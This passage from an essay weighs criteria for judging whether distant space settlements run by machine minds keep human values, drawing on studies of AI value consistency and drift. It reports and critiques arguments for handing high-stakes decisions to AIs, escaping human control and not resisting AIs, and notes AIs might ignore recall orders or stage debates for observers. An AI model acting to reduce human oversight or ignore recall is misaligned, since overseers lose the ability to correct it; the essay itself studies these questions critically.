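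Telling the judge the facts could sway its verdict. A mind that wakes after 5,000 years to rule on a water dispute has a lot to learn first, and whoever writes the briefing decides what it hears and in what order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them compare their conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, the copies would presumably agree that something had gone wrong. A less informed copy could also question a better informed one. If the less informed copy heard an accurate summary of the other's reasoning and was sure that the other had broken a rule it never wanted broken, that would be a sign of drift.

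Finnveden and colleagues would also use a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to remove random drift. Like the vote among bits, this depends on errors being independent. If each of five judges is wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But copies of one mind have the same blind spots, and if all five judges make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

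For complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues would rather have a central source of interpretation that everyone else consults, but the delay in messages between stars makes that impractical, so distant settlements would need their own judges. These judges might begin as identical copies, but they would hear about different events and could build up different bodies of rulings. Finnveden and colleagues reply that settlements can stay faithful to the original without contact if each has stable values, and that an agreed procedure could resolve differences when they meet. That is true, but it assumes that the settlements' values would stay stable, which is in doubt.

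The method may also conflict with the values it is supposed to protect. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing human minds would be a serious wrong, and that AI systems might matter morally too. If a settlement's list of values includes care for all conscious minds, it could violate that value each time it wakes a judge.

### What correct learning can change

Error correction preserves data and makes programs run as written, but Finnveden and colleagues grant that it does not prevent changes that result from processing data correctly. For example, a machine doctor might start out wanting to relieve suffering and respecting a patient's right to refuse treatment. After seeing thousands of patients refuse treatment and die in pain over 300 years, it might override refusals it would once have accepted, even though everything it learned was accurate and no bit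 was ever corrupted.

Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which change with experience, and the values of advanced AI may turn out to be similar. If an AI instead kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered, protecting the file would be enough to prevent drift. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate unwanted drift, but they admit to having no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift".

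They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. It could ban new technology, and even philosophy, so that values that wouldn't withstand examination survive because nobody examines them. A settlement at another star can't rely on stagnation to the same degree. Its founders need new technology to reach the star, and its machines then have to learn to operate on a world that nobody has visited. The machines may learn good reasons to revise a value, and the reflection criterion determines whether that counts as a loss. But the content criterion requires the old values, and learning puts them at risk whether the reasons for revising them are good or bad.

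### When the concepts change

A goal stored in a separate, perfectly preserved file can still lose its meaning, because it is stated in terms of concepts that a learning mind may replace. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and the agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal is no longer well defined.

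His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so the definition may no longer refer to anything. The agent then has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can keep pursuing it.

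De Blanc proposed translating a goal from an old model to a new one by matching each new state with the old states that behave most like it, then giving the new state the value of its matches. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five squares. His program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the goal carried over unchanged. But it matched the new middle square about equally with the old second and third squares. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the translated goal would have counted the middle square as about half a success, even though the original goal did not define partial success.

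De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. Nobody could use it to translate a value such as respect for persons.

Values about persons would need translating if minds could be copied. Suppose a settlement's founders wrote "every person has one vote" and "nobody may kill a person". In their time, each person had one body, one set of memories and one point of view, so they never had to say which of these mattered. Then a settler makes a thousand copies of herself the night before an election. She gains a thousand votes if each separate point of view is a person, but none if a person is a set of memories. The same choice decides whether deleting a copy an hour later is murder or the loss of an hour's memories. The founders' past decisions don't favour either reading, because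 every earlier case fits both.

The settlement could wake a copy of a founder and ask her. But she would be forming a new opinion on the spot, and another copy might form a different one. She would also have a personal stake, since her vote and her right not to be deleted would depend on the ruling.

Humans have ontological crises too, as de Blanc notes. Doctors had a small one when ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. People who had always agreed on what it meant to be alive disagreed about these patients. A settlement of ordinary humans would face such cases too, so even it could not meet a criterion that required every old concept to keep one clear meaning.

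### Following a charter to the letter

A rule can also stop serving its purpose even though its words keep their meaning. Suppose the founders value privacy and write into their charter that no official may open a sealed letter. A thousand years later, nobody writes letters, and officials read every electronic message without ever breaking the charter. A rule can also fail by requiring something that has become harmful. A requirement to keep a third of all water in reserve protects lives in a settlement with a single leaking tank, but could kill people in a drought after the settlement has grown.

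The founders could record the purpose along with the rule, but then somebody has to judge what the purpose requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much such judgements differ. They gave three AI systems from different companies the whole of OpenAI's model specification, a long public document on how its AI systems should behave, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Any two of the systems agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

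One disputed response was a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. Two models judged it against the same wording about accuracy. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. The team designed its questions to set values against each other, so the judges would probably have agreed more often on everyday requests, but a settlement on a new world will face hard cases too.

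### How consistent AI systems' values are

A settlement with one stored mind as its judge would avoid disagreements between readers, but only if that mind judged consistently. Current AI systems are fairly consistent when someone repeats a question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of questions.

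They do worse when the circumstances change. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. In one experiment, the options came from a set of 50 possible outcomes. The team posed some of the questions plainly and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They used the choices to calculate how much of one outcome a model would accept in exchange for another, such as how many lives in one region it treated as equal to a life elsewhere. The broad order of priorities stayed much the same from task to task, but the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47.

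In the two-goods example, an agent that starts by weighting discovery and enjoyment equally, and then shifts the ratio by a factor of 2.47, divides its budget about 71:29. If the true value is √(xy), it still achieves 91% of the maximum. That loss is real but far from ruinous, and the split is only just outside the 30:70 to 70:30 range that represented human variation in the example. A model writing a video script may also choose what it expects the speaker to prefer, in which case some of the measured change reflects the role it is playing.

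The finding is still a problem for the plan to consult a stored mind. Nobody retrained the models between tasks, so each model used the same stored data for every answer, and perfect error correction would have made no difference. A reset judge could likewise give one ruling when asked for a legal opinion and a different one when asked for a speech.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the options themselves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test on 25% to 54% of the comparisons with their reasoning mode off, and on 58% to 74% with it on. A single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, so the models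 are probably more coherent than these percentages suggest. The largest model did worse than the middle one in both modes, which gives little support to the hope that size alone makes models more coherent.

### How further training changes them

Machines in a settlement would also have to learn new things and train their replacements. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how extra training affects models' opinions. They chose survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently, and trained small open models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers were generally more one-sided than the mixture. A slight majority in the training material could therefore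 grow if each generation of machines taught the next.

Whether later training could undo a preference depended on the method. The team made eleven versions of one model, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Every version became balanced when trained to copy a roughly even mixture of answers. An even mixture changed the versions little when the team used a method that rewards a model for preferring one answer to another. With some sequences of methods, no mixture could restore balance in certain versions. These results fit *Value Drifts* (2025), in which models that had learned their positions on topics such as abortion by copying examples mostly kept them through later training on preferences.

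Liu and colleagues also found that models with similar answers can differ in how easily further training changes them. They took models that had been through three stages of training and trained them on the opposing group's answers. Models that had leaned the same way throughout the three stages switched sides on 25% to 28% of the questions where they had agreed with their own group, compared with 62% to 83% for models whose leaning had reversed along the way. An inspector who compared only the answers from before this last round of training could have missed the difference.

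Smaller models moved towards a larger model's political and religious opinions even when the team trained them only on the larger model's answers to mathematics problems. So a settlement couldn't keep its values steady just by reviewing the lessons that mention values.

These experiments used small models and survey answers, and the researchers were deliberately shifting the opinions. They don't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who are describing future minds that engineers design for stability and test at great expense. But they show that copying a current AI system exactly would not guarantee that it keeps applying its values in the same way.

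### What an observer could check

The specification, whether a text or a stored mind, can be preserved exactly, and an observer on Earth could easily check that it had been. Before launch, the founders would compute a short code from the whole file, using a method that gives a different code if even one bit changes. Centuries later, the settlement could recompute the code and transmit it. A match would be good evidence that an intact copy existed, but not that anyone there had consulted it since landing.

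No method of storage can guarantee how the settlement applies the specification to new cases, so an observer would have to test that separately. The founders could write several hundred imaginary disputes, record their own rulings, and keep both on Earth. An observer could later send the disputes to the settlement, each in several wordings, and compare its rulings with the founders'. The observer could then ask for the settlement's real decisions in similar disputes, to see whether those in control acted as the answers suggested.

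A fair standard is for the settlement to agree with the founders as much as other people who have read the same specification do. Perfect agreement would be too much to ask, because human settlers wouldn't achieve it either. The test would have to be repeated, since a settlement that passes once may still be easy to change. The test would also become less informative over time, because the founders can't write disputes about things they have no concept of.

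## Judging by how minds reflect on their values

The content criterion counts every change in a settlement's values as a loss, but people rarely think of their own changes that way. A woman who once opposed marriage between Black and white people, and later came to accept it, will probably say that she was wrong, not that she lost a value. She may be prouder of having changed her mind than of any opinion she has kept since childhood. If she cares most about being able to notice and correct such mistakes, a settlement could preserve what matters to her while dropping much of what its founders believed. The reflection criterion suits people like her, since it requires only that the minds there revise their values as humans do.

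A way of revising values may also work better around other stars than a list of values. Founders can't rule in advance on disputes they have no concept of, but minds that reason as the founders did could work out answers when those disputes arose.

Still, the impression that past changes were improvements is weaker evidence than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that people alive now got their values from the history they are judging, so they would probably approve of its direction whichever way it had gone. Some changes also look bad by particular standards. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing might regret that families became smaller, since the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing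 more than 70 billion land animals a year. A defender of the reflection criterion therefore has to explain what makes a change in values an improvement.

### Accounts of good reflection

The best-known account comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she keeps revising one or the other until they fit together.

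Suppose a man believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. These beliefs are inconsistent, so reflective equilibrium requires him to give one up, but it doesn't determine which. Rawls thought a person should consider every plausible moral view and the arguments for it, including views far from her own, so she might change her mind radically. He left open whether two people who did this thoroughly would end up with the same principles.

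The method's result also depends on the judgements a person starts with. A mind that started with the considered judgement that pain is good could reach an equilibrium in which its principles and judgements fit together perfectly, but its values would hardly be human.

Ideal-advisor theories hold instead that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. Joe Carlsmith has collected examples that show the appeal of this idea. A man dotes on a puppy that is really a robot with no feelings. A woman is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. A man trapped under a boulder can't bring himself to cut off his hand, although he will die if he doesn't. Each of them would want something different if they knew more or thought more calmly, and most of us would side with that wiser self.

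The philosopher David Sobel criticized the idea in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare the lives a person could lead, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside, and nobody can know them all at once. For example, a villager who has never heard of any other way of life may have a contentment that an advisor with memories of fifty lives can't experience. The advisor could forget the other lives for a while, but then she couldn't compare them. Sobel also suggested that a perfect advisor might regard an ordinary person's life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

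Connie Rosati added a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People's characters shape how they experience things, so an advisor able to appreciate every life would need traits that the person she advises never had. After enough changes she is a different person, and it is no longer obvious why her wishes should count as advice from oneself. Similarly, as minds in a settlement spend centuries improving their ability to reflect, people on Earth may have less reason to regard the values those minds reach as their own.

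In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to everyone at once, looking for a goal to give an extremely powerful AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the basic step with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his choice without giving him what he wanted. The AI would likewise predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be.

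The AI would then act only where the predictions agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly all humans, however far one extrapolates them, might want not to become paperclips, though they might disagree about other things. This is a cautious way to treat disagreement, but it leaves the AI with very little to do if people's extrapolated wishes agree on very little.

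### What would make reflection human

The words "in the way humans do" have to exclude something. If we required only that a mind revise its values by reasoning, almost any intelligent agent with conflicting aims and the power to alter them could easily qualify. For example, a machine that valued both conquest and mercy could notice that mercy kept losing it battles, and delete mercy. It would have examined its values, found a conflict and resolved it.

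Requiring a mind to reflect exactly as humans do has the opposite fault, because humans have no single process to copy. People pray, consult their elders, read novels, argue in court and sleep on decisions. Some give up an intuition as soon as it conflicts with an elegant principle, while others give up the principle. Any group of human settlers would reflect differently from most of humanity.

One option between these extremes is to require that the minds at other stars respond to the same considerations as humans do. Suffering, broken promises, unfair shares and the wishes of parents all count for something in human arguments. A mind that gave no weight to a creature's pain would soon reach conclusions we couldn't follow. But caring about pain for its own sake is already a value, so this requirement brings back a short list of required values. The list is looser than those in the content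 criterion, because it doesn't fix how much each consideration weighs and lets the minds discover new ones.

Perhaps the minds also need human emotions. People often change their values after a feeling rather than an argument, as when someone visits a slaughterhouse and stops eating meat. Carlsmith describes a man who knows that the price of a grand piano would save several lives from malaria and still leans towards the piano. He would donate the money if he imagined those lives vividly. An observer on Earth probably couldn't tell whether a machine feels anything. But the observer could find out whether a vivid account of a famine changes the settlement's decisions when bare figures don't, which would at least slightly resemble the effect of emotion in humans.

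Arguing with others also matters, because opponents are good at catching the excuses people make for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that societies moved away from slavery and other forms of subjugation partly because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital workers who never complain. A settlement whose victims couldn't object would lack one of the main ways humans have found their moral mistakes, however well its rulers reasoned among themselves. Debate among a thousand copies of one ruler wouldn't replace the victims' objections, because the copies would all miss the same things.

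On the strictest reading, human reflection requires a human life, with a helpless childhood, an aging body, and the deaths of parents and friends. These experiences shape what people come to care about, but requiring them would rule out every machine without examining any, and might also rule out human settlers whose medicine lets them live for a thousand years. The best candidates for a standard are shared considerations and open argument, because they exclude some minds, ordinary settlers could meet them, and they leave records that someone could inspect.

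### Two arguments and their order

Even a mind that meets these requirements may reach its conclusions by accident. Suppose the founders of a settlement promised its first crew that nobody would ever mine the valley where they landed. The crew are now dead and the settlement needs the valley's ore. A mind there considers two arguments.

- Argument A: The crew gave years of their lives in reliance on the promise, so breaking it would wrong them. People can therefore be wronged by things they never experience.
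- Argument B: Nothing can be good or bad for someone who experiences nothing. The dead experience nothing, so nobody can wrong them.

If the mind accepts A first, it rejects B because it has a counterexample to B's opening claim. If it accepts B first, it rejects A because it has a reason to deny that the crew can be wronged.

| Heard first | Heard second | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | The promise still binds, so leave the valley alone |
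| B | A | Nobody can wrong the dead, so mine the valley |

Two minds that heard the arguments in different orders would have the same information. They could both have reasoned without a mistake in logic, and hearing both arguments again wouldn't change either one's conclusion. With ten unrelated pairs of arguments like this, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of conclusions. Two minds that heard every pair in random order would agree on all ten about one time in a thousand.

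A careful mind could hear both arguments before accepting either. It could also become less confident after noticing that it would have accepted whichever argument it heard first. The order of the arguments would then not directly determine its conclusion, but it would still need some way to choose between them. It might trust the simpler principle or the stronger intuition, and it may have acquired that preference by a similar accident.

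In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines this problem, among others, for the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. He points out that much of real life depends on the order in which things happen. For example, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. Unlimited reflection might not remove this effect. He also imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Telling him to "consider everything" doesn't help him decide whether to read it.

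His most memorable example is a version of himself with full information, which he thinks would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" presents his ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. He warns Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become alien despite his human origins, and Joe has no obvious way to tell which.

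To settle the matter, Joe would need to know which procedures for improving a mind are the right ones. Knowing every fact isn't enough, because the facts don't determine what to want when two desires conflict. Joe could use the procedure he favours now, but he may be torn between several, and his present preference could itself be mistaken. Asking which procedure his idealized self would favour is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, since a man brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably say the brainwashing had shown him the truth. Adding more supervisors doesn't help either, because any check, such as ten copies of Joe reviewing each step for a thousand years, could be made more thorough with more copies and more time.

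Carlsmith still sees some value in reflection. Almost no plausible version of him would devote the universe to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Where his possible selves disagree, he thinks none of them has authority over him unless he grants it. One of his friends worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

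The answer applies to settlements too. Accidents of order affect human reflection, so a settlement that reached a strange conclusion through such an accident could still have reflected in a human way. It would meet the criterion, but people on Earth would not be obliged to adopt its conclusion.

### Whether reflection converges

These accidents would matter less if the different routes eventually led to the same conclusions. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have a reason to expect this, because on their view at most one of the two conclusions about the valley is correct, and minds that keep inquiring have some chance of finding out which. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral traditions agree, and he compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of one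 mountain. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued that when we say someone has a reason to act, we are claiming that all fully rational people would want the act done in those circumstances. If he is right, people already assume this kind of agreement in ordinary talk about reasons.

Some arguments for convergence don't depend on realism. Many moral disputes rest on factual ones, as when two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could resolve many such disputes and expose errors of reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, suspects that human brains are bad at philosophy, and he compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. There is also some historical evidence for convergence. In the World Values Survey, societies that industrialize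 tend to move from traditional values to secular ones, and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression, and most dictatorships now claim to be democracies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless think convergence is unlikely, and doubt that present agreement is good evidence for it. As with the rival theories of a good life, agreement on goods such as health and wealth may end once people have plenty of both. Some agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, when the United States government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Above all, humans have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close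 after a hundred miles.

The walking comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose two walkers each take one-metre steps in random directions. After a million steps, they will typically be about 1,400 metres apart. Now suppose that each step also moves them 1% of the way towards the same tree. They will then typically be about ten metres apart, however long they walk. A very weak pull is enough to keep them together, so the disagreement about convergence is largely about whether such a pull exists.

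For a moral realist, moral facts could lead minds that reflect on their values to agree. For everyone else, the most likely source of agreement is human nature, since people with similar bodies and feelings keep returning to similar concerns. That would work for human settlers, but less well for minds that can redesign themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people with advanced technology could copy themselves into software and then change into a million different forms, each with its own AI advisors.

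They also argue that convergence isn't likely whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct morality would probably seem bizarre to most people, who might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it in case it moved them to act against their own interests. If there aren't, people would have to settle too many open questions in the same way. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or machine produces them most efficiently. People would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far a person may move from her starting point.

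Their high standard for convergence requires most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to be significantly motivated to act on it. MacAskill also estimates that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5% to 10% of the value it could have. This is not the probability of convergence, because it also allows for trade between people who still disagree. He once put it below 1%.

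Their case is strongest against agreement on fine details, which matters a good deal if value is fragile, and weaker against agreement on what to avoid. People who could never agree on the best use of a galaxy might all reject filling it with torture chambers, just as nearly all of Carlsmith's possible selves reject the bricks. Someone who mainly hopes that distant settlements won't be horrible needs only this limited agreement. But it is probable at best, and thoughtful people have defended many horrors.

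### A faithful process that ends in cruelty

In a hypothetical settlement, machine minds argue openly and care about suffering, fairness and promises. Its first centuries are hard, and the minds that have suffered most are the calmest in a crisis. Philosophers there conclude that pain builds character. Others object that it is unfair that only some receive this benefit. Eventually the settlement puts every new mind through a year of agony, and most adults say they are grateful for theirs. Nobody lied to them or tampered with their thinking. Humans have done comparable things, from painful initiation rites to the careful rules European jurists once wrote for torturing suspects.

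Human values have reached this settlement by the reflection criterion as it stands. Some people will accept that. Others will insist that the process must have gone wrong somewhere because no sound reflection could end in cruelty. If the conclusion is their only evidence of a fault, they are judging by a content list whose single item is the rejection of cruelty, and no longer by the process.

An observer may still be able to fault how the settlement reflected without mentioning cruelty, because the new minds had no say and the adults had a strong motive to believe that their own pain had been worthwhile. A rule that everyone affected must be able to object would probably exclude a good deal of cruelty, but not all of it. Some victims can't speak, and humans have heard the case made on behalf of farm animals many times and still farm them.

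A person who still refuses to count such a settlement can add the limit that the minds may revise any value except the one against cruelty. This mixes the two criteria. If the founders drew the limit badly, the settlement could never correct it, and somebody would still have to interpret "cruelty" in situations the founders never imagined. I suspect most people who say they care only about the process would accept these drawbacks once they pictured the new minds in their first year.

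### Handing decisions to reflective machines

Some people want values to keep changing, with AIs directing the change. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

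Before the handover, he wants people to have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims. He also wants the AIs to be excellent at philosophy, to have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and to have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. They should remain willing to change their values, because he thinks locking in the morality of the 21st century would be a disaster. He grants that current AIs' preferences aren't stable enough.

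He bases his case on comparing three futures. In the best, someone optimizes the world according to the right values. In the second, the world follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories. In the third, nobody guides the world by any particular morality. He expects this third future if humans stay in charge, because few people study moral arguments or act on the ones they accept. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10% of the best future, and the unguided world less than 10% of the compromise, which would make the unguided world worth less than 1% of the best. These guesses explain why he would accept considerable risk to avoid human control.

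He answers the fear that the AIs would arrive at alien values by arguing that values will drift anyway unless somebody locks them in, so the problem is not specific to his plan. This overlooks how fast values drift. People may reasonably prefer a change that takes a thousand years, with chances to object along the way, to one that an AI completes in a week. He also proposes a deal in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs decide what happens further away. This might protect human values at home, but it would leave every other star to the AIs.

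The most serious objection is that nobody could tell whether the AIs were reflecting well. Adelstein says that handing power to an AI after just any reflection could be disastrous, so his plan depends on recognizing good reflection. He suggests surveying professional philosophers about the AIs' abilities, designing tests of philosophical skill, and then asking the AIs whether objective moral truths exist. Yet in a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable and that success isn't guaranteed. The philosophers surveyed might be impressed by the AIs' arguments even if the AIs were only better at arguing. Asking the AIs relies on the ability in doubt, and Carlsmith's brainwashed lover of paperclips would say that he reflects well.

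Adelstein compares a human veto over a wise AI to an amateur's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that Carlsen wins his games, and ethics has no similarly clear result to show that the AI is right.

Adelstein's best reply is that people already entrust the future to their descendants without checking their philosophy. That is true, but parents have some evidence about their children, who grow up among them and respond to many of the same considerations. An AI that responded to them too would deserve some of the same trust, and one that didn't would need to earn it another way. Adelstein would also like an early handover to be reversible, perhaps through something like a constitutional convention. That might be a safeguard on Earth, but an order to return power would take years to reach another star, and the AIs there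 would have to choose to obey it.

### Testing the process from outside

An observer who can't check a settlement's conclusions can still examine how it reaches them. Before launch, the founders would have to decide which considerations must carry some weight, who must be able to object, and whether to rule out any conclusions. They would also need results from human groups for comparison.

One test measures how much conclusions depend on the order in which arguments are heard. The observer sends the same arguments, in random orders, to many separate groups in the settlement that aren't copies of a single mind, then compares the spread of their conclusions with the spread among human groups given the same test. If every group gives the same answer whatever it hears, the arguments probably aren't affecting their conclusions. If the answers vary far more than human ones, accidents have more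 influence there than they do among people.

The observer could also slip in bad arguments, such as one that depends on a false claim about the settlement's water supply. Minds that reflect well should reject these more often than they reject sound arguments. Human settlers would pass both tests with ordinary human scores. The machine that deleted mercy to win battles would struggle to show that it had ever treated anyone's suffering as a reason.

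The settlement's history would be harder to fake than its answers. An observer could ask what prompted each major change in its values, who opposed the change, what happened to them afterwards, and whether the settlement has ever reversed a change it came to regret. Without records of these changes, people on Earth might be listening to debates staged for visitors while the settlement makes its decisions elsewhere.

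## Judging by descent from human culture

The descent criterion requires a distant culture to be related to ours as Italian is related to Latin. No generation of Romans gave up its parents' language for a new one. Children learned to talk from the adults around them, with small changes that added up to a different language over two thousand years. In the same way, a settlement could gradually drop its founders' values, and their way of arguing about values, and still meet the criterion.

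In *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* (2016), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel describes language change as descent with modification, the term biologists use for species. Words correspond to genes, and teaching and imitation to the copying of DNA. Some words survive with a narrower meaning. *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* gives the example of the Old English *hund*, which meant any dog. English speakers replaced it with the unrelated word *dog* but kept *hound* for hunting dogs and a few breeds.

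Resemblance is a poor guide to descent. The English *wheel* and the Sanskrit *cakra* come from the same ancient word, though they sound little alike. In Mbabaram, an Aboriginal language of Queensland, the word for a dog was also "dog", but by coincidence. The descent criterion counts only relations like the first.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for treating machines as heirs in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay crystals and that DNA, at first only a useful addition, later took over from them. Moravec thought that machines were taking over from DNA in a similar way and would carry on human culture without human bodies. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and would be our children.

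Robin Hanson credits both men in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), but he drops the metaphor and says that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He explains why in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of natural selection, a thing spreads if it tends to cause similar things that have the same tendency. Hanson calls the later things its descendants, whatever they are made of. DNA is one way to pass on features, and culture is another. He thinks culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, according to the essay, or for hundreds of thousands, according to the post.

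People want AIs to share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. Hanson expects those AIs to pass the tendencies on when they help build better ones. He concludes that AIs will be humanity's descendants, and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake, because selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones.

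Hanson compares AI with space settlement. Someone might want to stop people leaving the Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those at home and might kill them. Hanson thinks this treats people who don't exist yet as a rival tribe, when they would be some of our descendants. He allows an exception for anyone who expects their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. Those who fear that their descendants will do badly among machines could claim the same exception.

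### Objections to the argument

One commenter under Hanson's post objected to his use of "descendant", since few evolutionary biologists would apply the word to anything but biological offspring. This objection is weak because the descent criterion is explicitly about culture, and linguists already speak of descendant languages without causing confusion.

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that a human being carries several lines of inheritance, including DNA and culture, and that each has its own descendants. AIs might inherit our culture while our DNA died out. Someone who objects to that would be defending one line against a competitor, which need not be a mistake. The post adds that under Hanson's definition, the gut bacteria a person excretes would also count as descendants. A settlement can therefore belong to one human lineage and not to another, so anyone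 who uses the word "descendant" has to say which lineage they mean.

The same commenter who disliked the word also pointed out that Hanson gives no reason to care. Instinct and tradition lead people to care about their biological children and grandchildren, but applying the word to machines doesn't transfer that feeling. Another commenter doubted that people value descendants as such, and thought people were attached to particular people and to traits that humans share.

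Hanson thinks human values will change greatly even without AI, and that reasoning will have little to do with it. Carlsmith asks why we should welcome this change if it leads later humans to make a world that is worthless by our standards, even after we fully understand it. He thinks someone who cares about the future would have a reason to try to influence it. But he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling later generations, and he credits Hanson with noticing a real problem there.

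The objection succeeds against Hanson's advice, but descent still matters to many people, who want something of their own culture to continue after them, even in forms they wouldn't like. A Yiddish speaker may be glad that a great-grandchild still uses a dozen Yiddish words, without approving of anything the great-grandchild does. The descent criterion tests whether that wish is met, while the question of whether people would approve of such heirs falls under the endorsement criterion.

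### Kicked pebbles

Hanson acknowledges that his definition of descendants is broad. If someone kicks pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the other pebbles are technically the kicker's descendants. So are the stones in an avalanche that someone triggers, a computer virus, and a novel and any later novels that imitate it. He considers most of these poor descendants, because they inherit few features or their line soon ends. He thinks the descendants most worth helping are those that inherit more features from us, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread in many circumstances.

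If a criterion required only a causal chain from human culture, almost anything a probe caused would meet it, even the crater it made on landing. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Descent can also be a matter of degree, and a usable criterion needs a threshold for how much the later culture inherited.

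The threshold has to refer to human culture and require, for example, that the heirs took over a large part of some human society's language, knowledge, stories, skills and customs. Hanson says AIs are inheriting "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting," but that can't serve as the threshold, because a pebble also inherits everything it is capable of inheriting, which is a direction and a speed.

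### The arithmetic of loss

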